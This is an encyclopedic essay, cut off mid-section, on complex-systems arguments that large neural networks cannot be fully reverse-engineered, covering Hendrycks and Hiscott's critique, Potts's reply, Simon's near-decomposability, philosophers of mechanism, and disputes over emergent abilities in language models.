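# Complex-systems arguments against fully reverse-engineering neural networks

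## The argument and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and causal steps that produce its behaviour. Its practitioners often call this reverse engineering, since they start with a finished network that nobody wrote by hand and try to recover how it works. The complex-systems argument is an objection to the more ambitious forms of this project. People who make it hold that a large network is more like the weather or a brain than a clock, and that nobody can understand such a system by inspecting its parts one at a time. Both sides agree that researchers who have a network's file can read every number in it, but they disagree about how much a person could understand by doing so.

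### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a large calculation. It takes in text as lists of numbers, multiplies and adds these numbers many times, and produces another list. In a language model, this list gives a probability for each possible next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. The multipliers, called weights, stay fixed once training ends, and large language models have billions of them. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input.

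The calculation runs through a series of layers, each taking its input from the layers before it. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models, a layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each word, a head calculates how much weight to give the words before it and copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, then process each position separately. An MLP consists of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

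Much of the argument depends on the term "nonlinear". Suppose one input contributes 3 to a neuron's total and another contributes −5. The first input alone gives an output of 3. The second alone gives 0, and so do both together, because the total is negative in both cases. The first input's effect on the output therefore depends on whether the second is present.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the transformer's bookkeeping as a running sum. If h is the list of activations that one layer hands to the next, then

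h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the end of the network, it equals the original input plus everything the components have added, which makes the transformer convenient for studying what a particular component contributed. But the sum is harder to take apart than it looks, because each component calculates its contribution from the running total it receives, which includes the contributions of earlier components.

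Engineers choose a network's number of layers, its training text and the rule for adjusting its weights. They start from random weights, have the network predict the next word of some text, measure the error, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeat. Nobody writes down a rule for forming plurals or the date of a battle, and the training procedure does not explain what the resulting weights mean. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A trained network has no equivalent of a program's source code, in which a programmer has named the variables and usually left comments, so researchers must discover afterwards whatever internal organisation it has.

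### What an explanation would look like

Researchers usually describe their discoveries in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

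A simple example contains both a feature and a circuit. If a story introduces a woman as Petra Novak and mentions "Petra" again some pages later, "Novak" is a good guess for the next word. Barez and colleagues describe how a very small transformer, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, makes such predictions. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Novak" then carries the information that the preceding word was "Petra", which is a feature. A head in the second layer, the induction head, gives most of its weight to positions whose preceding word matches the current one. At the second "Petra", it therefore gives most of its weight to the position of "Novak" and raises the probability of that word coming next. The two heads and the connection between them form the circuit.

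Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output and seeing what changes. They may replace the output with zeros, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network normally gives "Novak" a score of 10, and that the score drops to 2 when a researcher overwrites the two heads. The circuit then accounts for 80% of the score, a share that Barez and colleagues call its necessity. The opposite experiment overwrites everything except the two heads. If the score is then 7, the circuit alone preserves 70% of the original score, which is its sufficiency.

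Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the network's computation, and not only its outputs. An explanation that the network has memorised full names, including Petra Novak's, would predict the same next word as the explanation with the two heads. But these explanations describe different computations, so they predict different results for an ablation and for a name that no one has written before. Many papers use the term a little more narrowly, to mean that a circuit passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency.

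The two-layer network is a favourable case. Barez and colleagues write that in larger models the mechanism behind the same behaviour becomes more complex, though the principle stays the same. They also write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They cite no study for that range, so it is best taken as the impression of people who know the literature well.

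How much of a network researchers need to explain in this way depends on their purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic orientation, which seeks tools for particular safety problems and does not require full understanding, from an ambitious one, which seeks a complete and predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the ambitious programme when he writes that his colleague Chris Olah was among the first to try to open the black box systematically and "understand all its pieces". The complex-systems argument bears mainly on the ambitious programme, so a researcher who only wants to detect one kind of bad behaviour could accept most of the argument and continue that work.

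### The argument in four steps

The critics do not usually number their steps, but the reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Large neural networks are complex systems: they have very many parts, and the nonlinear interactions of those parts largely determine what the whole does.
2. Complex systems do not divide into parts that a person can understand separately and then recombine to account for the whole.
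3. A faithful account of a large network would therefore be too large, or too entangled, for a person to grasp.
4. So the reverse engineering of large networks will stay partial.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has defended versions of this argument. In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside argued that deep learning systems show many of the hallmarks of complex systems, including functions spread redundantly across the network, many weak nonlinear connections, internal content that organises itself as training reduces the error, and capabilities that appear without anyone planning them. They concluded that reductionism (explaining a whole by studying its parts one by one) is not enough, because it assumes that separating the parts does not distort the system's properties. In his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks writes that complex systems in general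 "defy conventional analysis methods that examine individual components in isolation".

Jacob Steinhardt's *Complex systems are hard to control* accepts step 1, classing deep networks as complex adaptive systems, but its subject is the difficulty of controlling them with standard engineering methods. Step 2 turns the classification into an objection to interpretability, and the strength of that objection depends largely on how strongly the parts interact. Herbert Simon's term "near-decomposability" describes systems whose interactions are strong within parts and weak between them, a middle case that step 2 as worded does not address.

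The "or" in Step 3 joins two different obstacles, size and entanglement. A telephone directory is too large for anyone to keep in mind, but every entry makes sense by itself. Entanglement can be an obstacle even in a small system, such as a few equations that fit on a postcard but have to be solved together. Adding more researchers, or automated ones, may help with size but do nothing about entanglement.

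### Hendrycks and Hiscott's version

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind had announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, then their leading method for extracting features. In April, Amodei had published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott side with the sceptics for several reasons, not all of which depend on one another.

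Hendrycks and Hiscott define a complex system as one that has countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components and shows emergent properties, which appear at a certain level of complexity and are absent from a smaller number of the same components. They point out that meteorologists do not follow single molecules, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. They add that the pioneers of deep learning found more complex systems to be more powerful, so the complexity that makes networks opaque also makes them capable. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument come from this strand.

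Another argument concerns tacit knowledge. A driver often cannot say why she chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott connect this with Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. They write that frontier models now have a similar level of complexity, so it seems ambitious to expect a clear step-by-step account of how such a model reasons. They add that it is only an assumption that the reasoning comes from specific processes humans can grasp. This is an argument by analogy from what a driver can report about her own choice to what an outside investigator could find out about a machine.

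The next strand concerns compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation has to be very short for a person to work with it. A related strand concerns edge cases, the rare and awkward inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott grant that identifying a model's core features can compress it a great deal, but they argue that this omits the long tail of exceptions, which much of the model's complexity exists to handle. They quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions. Omitting exceptions would be a serious loss for safety, since risks often arise in unusual cases. Together, the two strands imply that the interpreter at step 3 cannot give an account that includes the exceptions and is still short enough to hold in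 mind.

The last strand is the track record, and here the reasoning is of a different kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott go through five lines of work that in their view raised hopes and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produced images meant to show what activates a given neuron. Neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that matter most to a decision. One test found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
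- In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron showed a compelling pattern, which vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset.
- A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
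- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users typed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". The list is a little broader than its target because it includes saliency maps, which Barez and colleagues class as input attribution, a method that identifies which inputs matter without tracing the computation between input and output. More importantly, this record supports step 4 directly, without relying on the other three steps. Someone who doubts that networks are complex systems in any useful sense could still find the record discouraging, and someone who accepts steps 1 and 2 could attribute the failures to the methods being new.

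Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend trying to understand neural networks, but from the top down. In what they call representation engineering, researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons without first tracing circuits.

### Three strengths of conclusion

"Will stay partial" can mean several things, and a good deal of the quarrel seems to come from people reading it differently.

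The mildest reading is that full reverse engineering is possible but hard in practice. It would need better tools and so much time and labour that perhaps nobody will do it. Barez and colleagues hold a view of this kind. They list incomplete explanations, poor scaling and unreliable control among the limits of present methods, and describe them as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Peter Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, from late 2022, is far more pessimistic in tone, but it belongs here too because Park grants that a fine-grained causal understanding "may be theoretically achievable" given enough time and computing power. He expects future AI systems to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method could predict what they will do substantially faster than running them, and he thinks circuit-level interpretation may be intractable for researchers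 who are short of time.

A stronger reading is that any explanation a person can use will always be incomplete, even if researchers explain many behaviours well. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases suggests this reading. If it is right, making an explanation short enough to use means leaving something out, and better tools would not change that. Their wording is more cautious than their title. They call it "likely intractable" to spell out an AI's complete chain of thought, say that explaining a terabyte-sized model succinctly "may be intractable", and advise that "from a strategy perspective, we should assume it will not work out". They do not claim to have shown that success is impossible, and they add that researchers need not stop all exploration. Their position seems to fall between "hard in practice" and "always incomplete", closer to one or the other depending on the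 paragraph.

The strongest reading of the argument is that complete understanding is impossible in principle. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom treated neural networks as inscrutable black boxes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes a current version that he often hears in conversation, which holds that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them must also grow more complex, until they are useless to people. He does not attribute this view to a particular critic. A commenter under Park's essay appeals to theoretical limits to claim that mechanistic interpretability "does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety", but that claim is about safety and could be true even if somebody understood a network completely. Neither Park nor Hendrycks and Hiscott claim that complete understanding is impossible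 in principle.

The three readings require different evidence. Fifteen years of disappointing results would be some evidence that the work is hard in practice, but very little evidence that it is impossible, which would need something closer to a proof. It also matters what is being explained. The account of the two heads may be nearly complete for one behaviour of one tiny network, but no one has a comparably good account of everything a large model does.

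### Potts's reply

In an assessment written for a meeting of researchers in August 2025, Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, gives a general answer to the view that interpretability cannot succeed. He notes that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He says that on the face of it they should be much easier to understand than biological systems, and that biologists do not seem discouraged.

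A network is "closed" in the sense that its weights and input together determine what it calculates, without outside influences such as the weather or a bloodstream. It is "deterministic" in that the same input gives the same activations every time (the random choice among likely next words comes afterwards, and a researcher can make that repeatable too). A researcher can therefore record everything, change a single number, run the calculation again and attribute any difference to the change, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Barez and colleagues make the same comparison when they note that a network's internal states are readily available for observation and intervention. "Designed" needs qualifying, because people designed the architecture and the training procedure, but training produced the learned weights, which are what interpretability researchers want to understand.

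Potts does not claim that this settles the matter, and he does not dispute that networks are complex. He allows that present approaches to explanation may fail to deliver the insights the field needs, but says he is optimistic about finding other approaches and treats the sceptical position as a call to action. His reply gives a reason to expect the work to be easier than the comparison with living things suggests, which counts most directly against the claim that it is impossible.

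Park had already considered the advantage of easy access in *The limited upside of interpretability*. He accepts that researchers can examine the inside of a network far more easily than the inside of a brain, but he expects this to speed up the work only moderately. He thinks the difficulty comes from the system's complexity and would remain even if every part were visible. Much therefore depends on step 2, and on whether a network whose every number can be inspected can also be divided into parts that make sense separately.

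## When a system can be taken apart

Step 2 of the critics' argument holds that complex systems do not divide into parts that a person can understand separately. Herbert Simon, the social scientist and AI pioneer behind the term "near-decomposability", thought that many of them do. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) describes a complex system as a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole from the parts and their laws is "not a trivial matter". This description does not specify how strong the interactions are, and much of the paper concerns complex systems whose interactions are mostly weak. Complexity scientists count the paper among their field's foundational works, and Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* introduces it in a collection of them.

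### Near-decomposability

Simon's main example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

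Simon's general result is that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that the others affect it only in aggregate in the long run. In the building, a room responds to the average temperature next door, and the arrangement of warm and cold cubicles there hardly matters.

The exact definition uses a square table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference, with cubicles of the same room listed side by side. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers all fall in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small value, ε (epsilon). The observer has to choose how small ε must be, and Simon notes that fewer systems qualify as the standard gets stricter. He also says that such systems are common in nature, although they are a vanishingly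 small fraction of all conceivable systems.

Four variables are enough to see why ε matters. Call them a₁ and a₂ (the first pair) and b₁ and b₂ (the second pair), and think of them as temperatures. Heat flows at rate 1 within each pair and at rate 0.01 between matched members, a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂. For a₁ this gives

change in a₁ per unit of time = 1 × (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01 × (b₁ − a₁)

and the other three equations follow the same pattern. Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the differences within the pairs fade at a rate of about 2, while the gap between the pairs' averages fades at 0.02, a hundred times more slowly.

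Suppose the first pair starts at 80 and 40 degrees, and the second at 30 and 10. After two units of time, the difference within the first pair has shrunk from 40 degrees to 0.7, and the difference within the second from 20 to 0.4, but the gap between the pairs' averages has only shrunk from 40 to 38.4. A researcher who knew only about the first pair would predict that its temperatures are now 60.4 and 59.6. They are actually 59.6 and 58.9, so both predictions are off by less than one degree.

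Now raise the rate between the pairs to 1. The same researcher makes the same prediction, but the true values are 40.6 and 40.1.

| Rate between pairs | Differences within pairs fade at | Gap between pairs fades at | Error in the first pair's predicted average after two time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 to 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.8 degrees |
| 0.1 | 2 to 2.2 | 0.2 | 6.6 degrees |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 19.6 degrees |

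In the last row, a₁ exchanges heat with b₁ as fast as with a₂, so one could just as well group a₁ with b₁ as keep the original pairs. The whole system still has a short description, because the gap between the two averages shrinks at a single fixed rate. This happens because the example is symmetrical, with exactly one outside link for each variable. So a system can have a simple summary even when its parts are not separable.

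Weak links can also add up. If a₁ had links of 0.01 to a hundred outside variables, they would total 1, as much as its link to a₂. A system with Hendrycks and Hiscott's "countless weak, nonlinear connections" could therefore separate well or not at all, depending on how many of the connections cross between the parts and whether their effects tend to cancel out.

### What the label leaves open

All three rows of the table describe the same four variables with the same four links, so a reader could not tell them apart from a diagram of the connections or from being told that the system is complex.

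People have complained about the label before, on somewhat different grounds. In a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, habryka and Nora Ammann discussed whether the field has much to offer. Habryka said that he had several times worked hard to understand what some complex-systems researchers meant, only to conclude that they "weren't really saying anything". Ammann agreed that some work under the label is hollow, but she defended the better research, which she said shares methods from physics, network science and dynamical systems. In the comments, one reader added that no explanation they had found ever said what was *not* subject to complex systems theory.

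The same reader preferred a narrower definition by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, who reserves the term for systems that internally encode the world they live in. Krakauer includes brains and genomes but excludes hurricanes. A language model would plausibly qualify, since it stores a lot of information about the world its training text describes. But this definition doesn't address coupling either, so a network that satisfies it could be in any row of the table. To get from step 1 to step 2, a critic needs some estimate of how strongly the parts of a network interact.

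Getting one is harder for a network than for a building. Simon's theorem concerns systems that change over time according to fixed coefficients. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps, and how much one part affects another depends on the input, as with the neuron whose first input changed its output by 3 or not at all, depending on the second. Two parts might barely interact on ordinary text but interact strongly on rare inputs, where Hendrycks and Hiscott's edge cases would lie. Anyone claiming that a network is nearly decomposable therefore has to specify the range of inputs for which the claim holds.

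It also has to specify where one part ends and another begins. Simon points out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, so proximity may be a poor guide to which elements belong to the same part. In a neural network, the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their weights leaves the outputs unchanged.

Simon found economies to be nearly decomposable except for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries, and he loosened his definition to accommodate it. A transformer's residual stream closely resembles this exception because every component reads from it and adds to it. Any component can therefore influence any later one, and only the learned weights determine how much it does.

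### Parts, functions and putting them back together

Taking a system apart involves several steps, and a researcher can succeed at one and fail at the next. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes these steps for neural networks, drawing on a philosophical tradition that explains phenomena by their mechanisms. Structural decomposition divides a system into physical parts. Functional decomposition divides what the system does into smaller tasks. Localization matches the tasks to the parts, and recomposition combines the findings into a working model of the whole.

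In the example of Petra Novak, the attention heads are the physical parts. The tasks are to record the preceding word and to look for a position where that record matches the current word. Ablation provides evidence about which heads do which task, and a researcher could recompose the circuit by running the two heads without the rest. Dividing a network into physical parts is easy because its file lists every head and neuron. The difficulty lies in identifying the tasks, matching them to parts, and recomposing the system.

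Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, discusses a machine for which the obvious functional division is wrong. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the flywheel turns too fast, weighted arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that Watt's device has no such separate operations and used it as a model of how minds might work. Bechtel replies that the governor's parts do have different jobs, but these don't match the computer's steps. The arms convert speed into an angle, which the linkage can use to move the valve. If researchers don't find the steps a person would take when they look inside a neural network, they have ruled out one way of dividing the task, but there may be others.

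Evidence for localization can also mislead. Neuropsychologists have often inferred separate pathways from a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability but not another, and a second injury does the reverse. Bechtel reports that Plaut and colleagues produced this pattern in 1996 by damaging a single artificial network, so the pattern alone cannot prove that two pathways are wholly separate. But he thinks the network could produce it only because different parts were doing different things. The same caution applies to ablation in language models, where other components can also compensate for the ablated part and hide what it does.

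Bechtel replies that holists, who hold that everything in the brain depends on everything else, consider only two extremes. He and Robert Richardson write that life scientists tend to first credit one part with a whole ability, then divide the ability among several parts, and eventually discover feedback between them. In such an "integrated system", the parts constantly influence one another but still make different contributions. Bechtel's example is a 1991 map of the macaque visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible. Neuroscientists nevertheless credit different regions with processing colour, shape and movement.

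This kind of separability is weaker than Simon's. The parts can be strongly coupled as long as they do different things, but recomposition is then harder because nobody can predict how the whole behaves from parts studied in isolation. Showing that everything in a network is connected is not enough to rule out this kind of separability.

### More than the sum of its parts

Some objections to reverse engineering, including Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark about psychologists and neurons, assume that reverse engineering treats a system as a sum. In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1997) sets four conditions for a property of the whole to be "nothing more than the sum of its parts". The property must stay the same when someone swaps parts around or exchanges them for similar ones. It must remain of the same kind as the system grows or shrinks. It must survive dividing the system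 differently and reassembling it. Finally, the parts must not help or hinder one another in producing it. The mass of a heap of sand meets all four conditions, but very few other properties do.

An electronic oscillator fails them, as Wimsatt (2006) explains in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*. It contains an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor, none of which oscillates by itself, and a heap of these parts would not oscillate either. But engineers can use theory to derive the oscillator's frequency from the properties of the parts and the way they are wired together. Following the biologist Richard Levins, Wimsatt calls this a composed system: people can specify each part completely by studying it alone, and the system's behavior follows from the parts and their arrangement. Reverse engineering is aimed at systems of this kind, and a circuit diagram describes such an arrangement.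 So the remark about psychologists is true but is not an objection to reverse engineering.

Levins's third category, the evolved system, is more troubling for interpretability. Its parts have developed together and "are not even obviously separable", so it may be unclear what the relevant parts are. A trained network resembles both an engineered system and an evolved one. Anyone can calculate from a head's weights exactly what it would do with any input, as with a component in an engineer's circuit. But training adjusted all the heads together, and the role of a head's output depends on what later components do with it.

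Wimsatt thinks researchers easily convince themselves that a system is closer to the sum of its parts than it is. One cause is that they approximate curved relationships with straight lines, which can work well near one point and fail elsewhere. In a network, the effects of two small changes may therefore be additive on one input but not in general.

### Would training produce separable parts?

Simon used a parable to explain why he expected complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each. If a telephone call interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption makes him lose only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred each time a part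 is added, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora completes nine out of ten units. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex forms likewise evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms.

Gradient descent, the training rule that shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, adjusts a full set of weights rather than assembling loose pieces, and an interrupted run can resume from a saved file. Simon's example of a safe is a closer analogy. Opening a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each by guesswork would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. Gradient descent has something like a click for every weight at once, because it calculates which way to turn each weight slightly to reduce the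 error. But that direction depends on the other weights, whereas each dial on the safe clicks independently. Training works anyway, so its success is not much evidence that the resulting network has separable parts.

The usual training objective does not directly reward a network for having separate parts, because it measures only the network's outputs. Suppose one network stores "plural" in a variable p and "past tense" in a variable t. A second network stores (p + t)/√2 and (p − t)/√2 instead, so neither stored value corresponds to a single property. Its next layer recovers p and t by adding and subtracting. The two networks give the same outputs, and the common penalty on the sum of squared weights is also the same for both. This kind of mixing is possible in the residual stream, although normalisation steps complicate it slightly. It is less freely available among the neurons of an MLP,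 because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Mixing prevents researchers from matching functions to ready-made parts, but the functions themselves may still be separate, and a researcher who found the right directions could undo the mixing.

Useful interactions between functions would be a more serious obstacle. A human engineer avoids connecting two parts of a program for a tiny gain in accuracy, because someone will have to maintain the connection. Gradient descent doesn't take maintenance into account, so if a link between the parts of a network that handle grammar and geography makes the next word slightly easier to predict, training will tend to strengthen it.

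There are also reasons to think that a neural network could be taken apart. Simon suggested that most things in the world are only weakly connected with most other things. If he was right, a network that learns to predict text about the world may need few strong links between unrelated subjects. Some networks have also learned a division of labour. Bechtel describes a 1991 system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, which had three separate networks and a fourth that chose between them. The system sometimes had to identify a letter and sometimes had to locate it. During training, it came to use one network for location and another, with an extra layer of neurons, for identity. The designers had supplied the separate networks, though, and training only determined which network did which task. Many current language models use a descendant of this design, the mixture of experts, in which a router sends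 each token to a few of many subnetworks. These subnetworks do not necessarily have separate functions that a person would recognise.

Evidence about large trained networks is less encouraging, at least for the parts that engineers built in. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, write that neurons, individual weights and attention heads often fail to correspond cleanly to functions, so researchers increasingly look for more abstract or distributed units. This failure of localization doesn't by itself give a value for ε. A circuit's sufficiency score comes a little closer to giving one, because if a circuit works almost as well with everything else overwritten, little that matters crosses its boundary. Barez and colleagues roughly estimate that a typical circuit leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in a behaviour unexplained. That is hard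 to call negligible, though some of it may come from components that do the same job independently.

Simon wrote that complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. This is close to step 3 of the critics' argument, except that Simon's claim is conditional. He also admitted that people may find so much hierarchy in the world partly because they overlook whatever lacks it. Even some people who study complexity have doubted his confidence in near-decomposability. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his views on social systems "significantly incomplete" compared with later work on complex adaptive systems.

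### One correct division or several

Philosophers who write about interpretability mostly think that the search for parts is worthwhile, but their idea of a part is looser than the one many critics attack. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, propose studying sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by dividing up functions, locating them and experimenting on them. They count any structure that serves a function as a part, including a pattern spread over many neurons.

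Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. This explanation is useful even though it leaves most of CLIP's behaviour unexplained, so it is compatible with the critics' conclusion that reverse engineering will stay partial.

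Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one correct division. When researchers train sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which version is right. Many in the field treat this as a defect of the method. Williams and colleagues answer that biologists study the same organism as cells, organs and whole bodies without asking which division is the true one, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Wimsatt likewise expects that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions. Williams and colleagues also think interpretability researchers can dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism, since a mechanistic explanation need not treat the lowest level as the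 most important.

The four-variable example suggests a limit to this tolerance. With a rate of 0.01 between the pairs, one grouping predicts much better than the alternatives, whatever the researcher's purpose. The two pairings become equally good only at a rate of 1. How freely researchers can divide up a network is therefore partly an empirical question, and answering it requires the same measurements of coupling as the critics' argument. If several divisions are equally good, the goal of the ambitious programme would also have to change, because no single list of parts would be the complete account of the network.

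## What emergence does and does not imply

Critics often use emergence to argue that complex systems cannot be reverse-engineered. Hendrycks and Hiscott make emergent properties part of their definition of a complex system, and Steinhardt calls emergence a hallmark of such systems. But people in this debate use the word for at least four things: an ability that appears suddenly in larger models, a property that surprises people who know the parts, a property that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle, and a shorter description of a system that still predicts what it does. Whether an emergent system can be reverse-engineered depends on which of these a critic means.

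### Abilities that appear suddenly

Machine learning researchers usually call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues collected cases in which performance stays near random guessing as models grow and then climbs steeply. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

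In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its chance of earning the mark is p⁵. Four invented models, improving in equal steps, would score as follows:

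| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

As language models get larger, they may get steadily fewer tokens wrong, yet seem to learn addition suddenly if only fully correct answers count. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and when they set more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

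Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they noticed that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance.

Later work suggests that metrics explain many of the jumps but not all. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models through training and found that performance on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply once the models' average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when they measured the probability of the correct choice instead of marking answers right or wrong. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question whether counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong, but its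 answer is off by 7,000.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation, that apparent leaps in ability can come from random variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a leap or a smooth climb, depending on the seeds. Both groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous error score.

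There is also good evidence that model performance can be predictable. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed two collections of models, one with 1,186 and the other with 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the DataDecide experiments, in which continuous measures made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target computing power.

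Resolving this dispute won't show whether a network can be taken apart, because the curves compare different models and decomposition concerns the inside of a single model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) mentions a program that works only once its final control loop is in place. Its performance jumps when a programmer adds the loop, even if she wrote every part separately and could explain each one. A smooth curve doesn't settle the question either. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but his experiments concern how abilities grow with scale. Wimsatt's oscillator would be more than the sum of its parts even if engineers improved it gradually.

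Sudden abilities cause a practical problem for reverse engineering, because an explanation of a small model may not cover what a larger one can do. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the explanation may not even carry over to a second model of the same size, trained on the same data from a different random seed.

### Surprising, or impossible to deduce

Philosophers draw a different distinction, between strong and weak emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent if the truths about it are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

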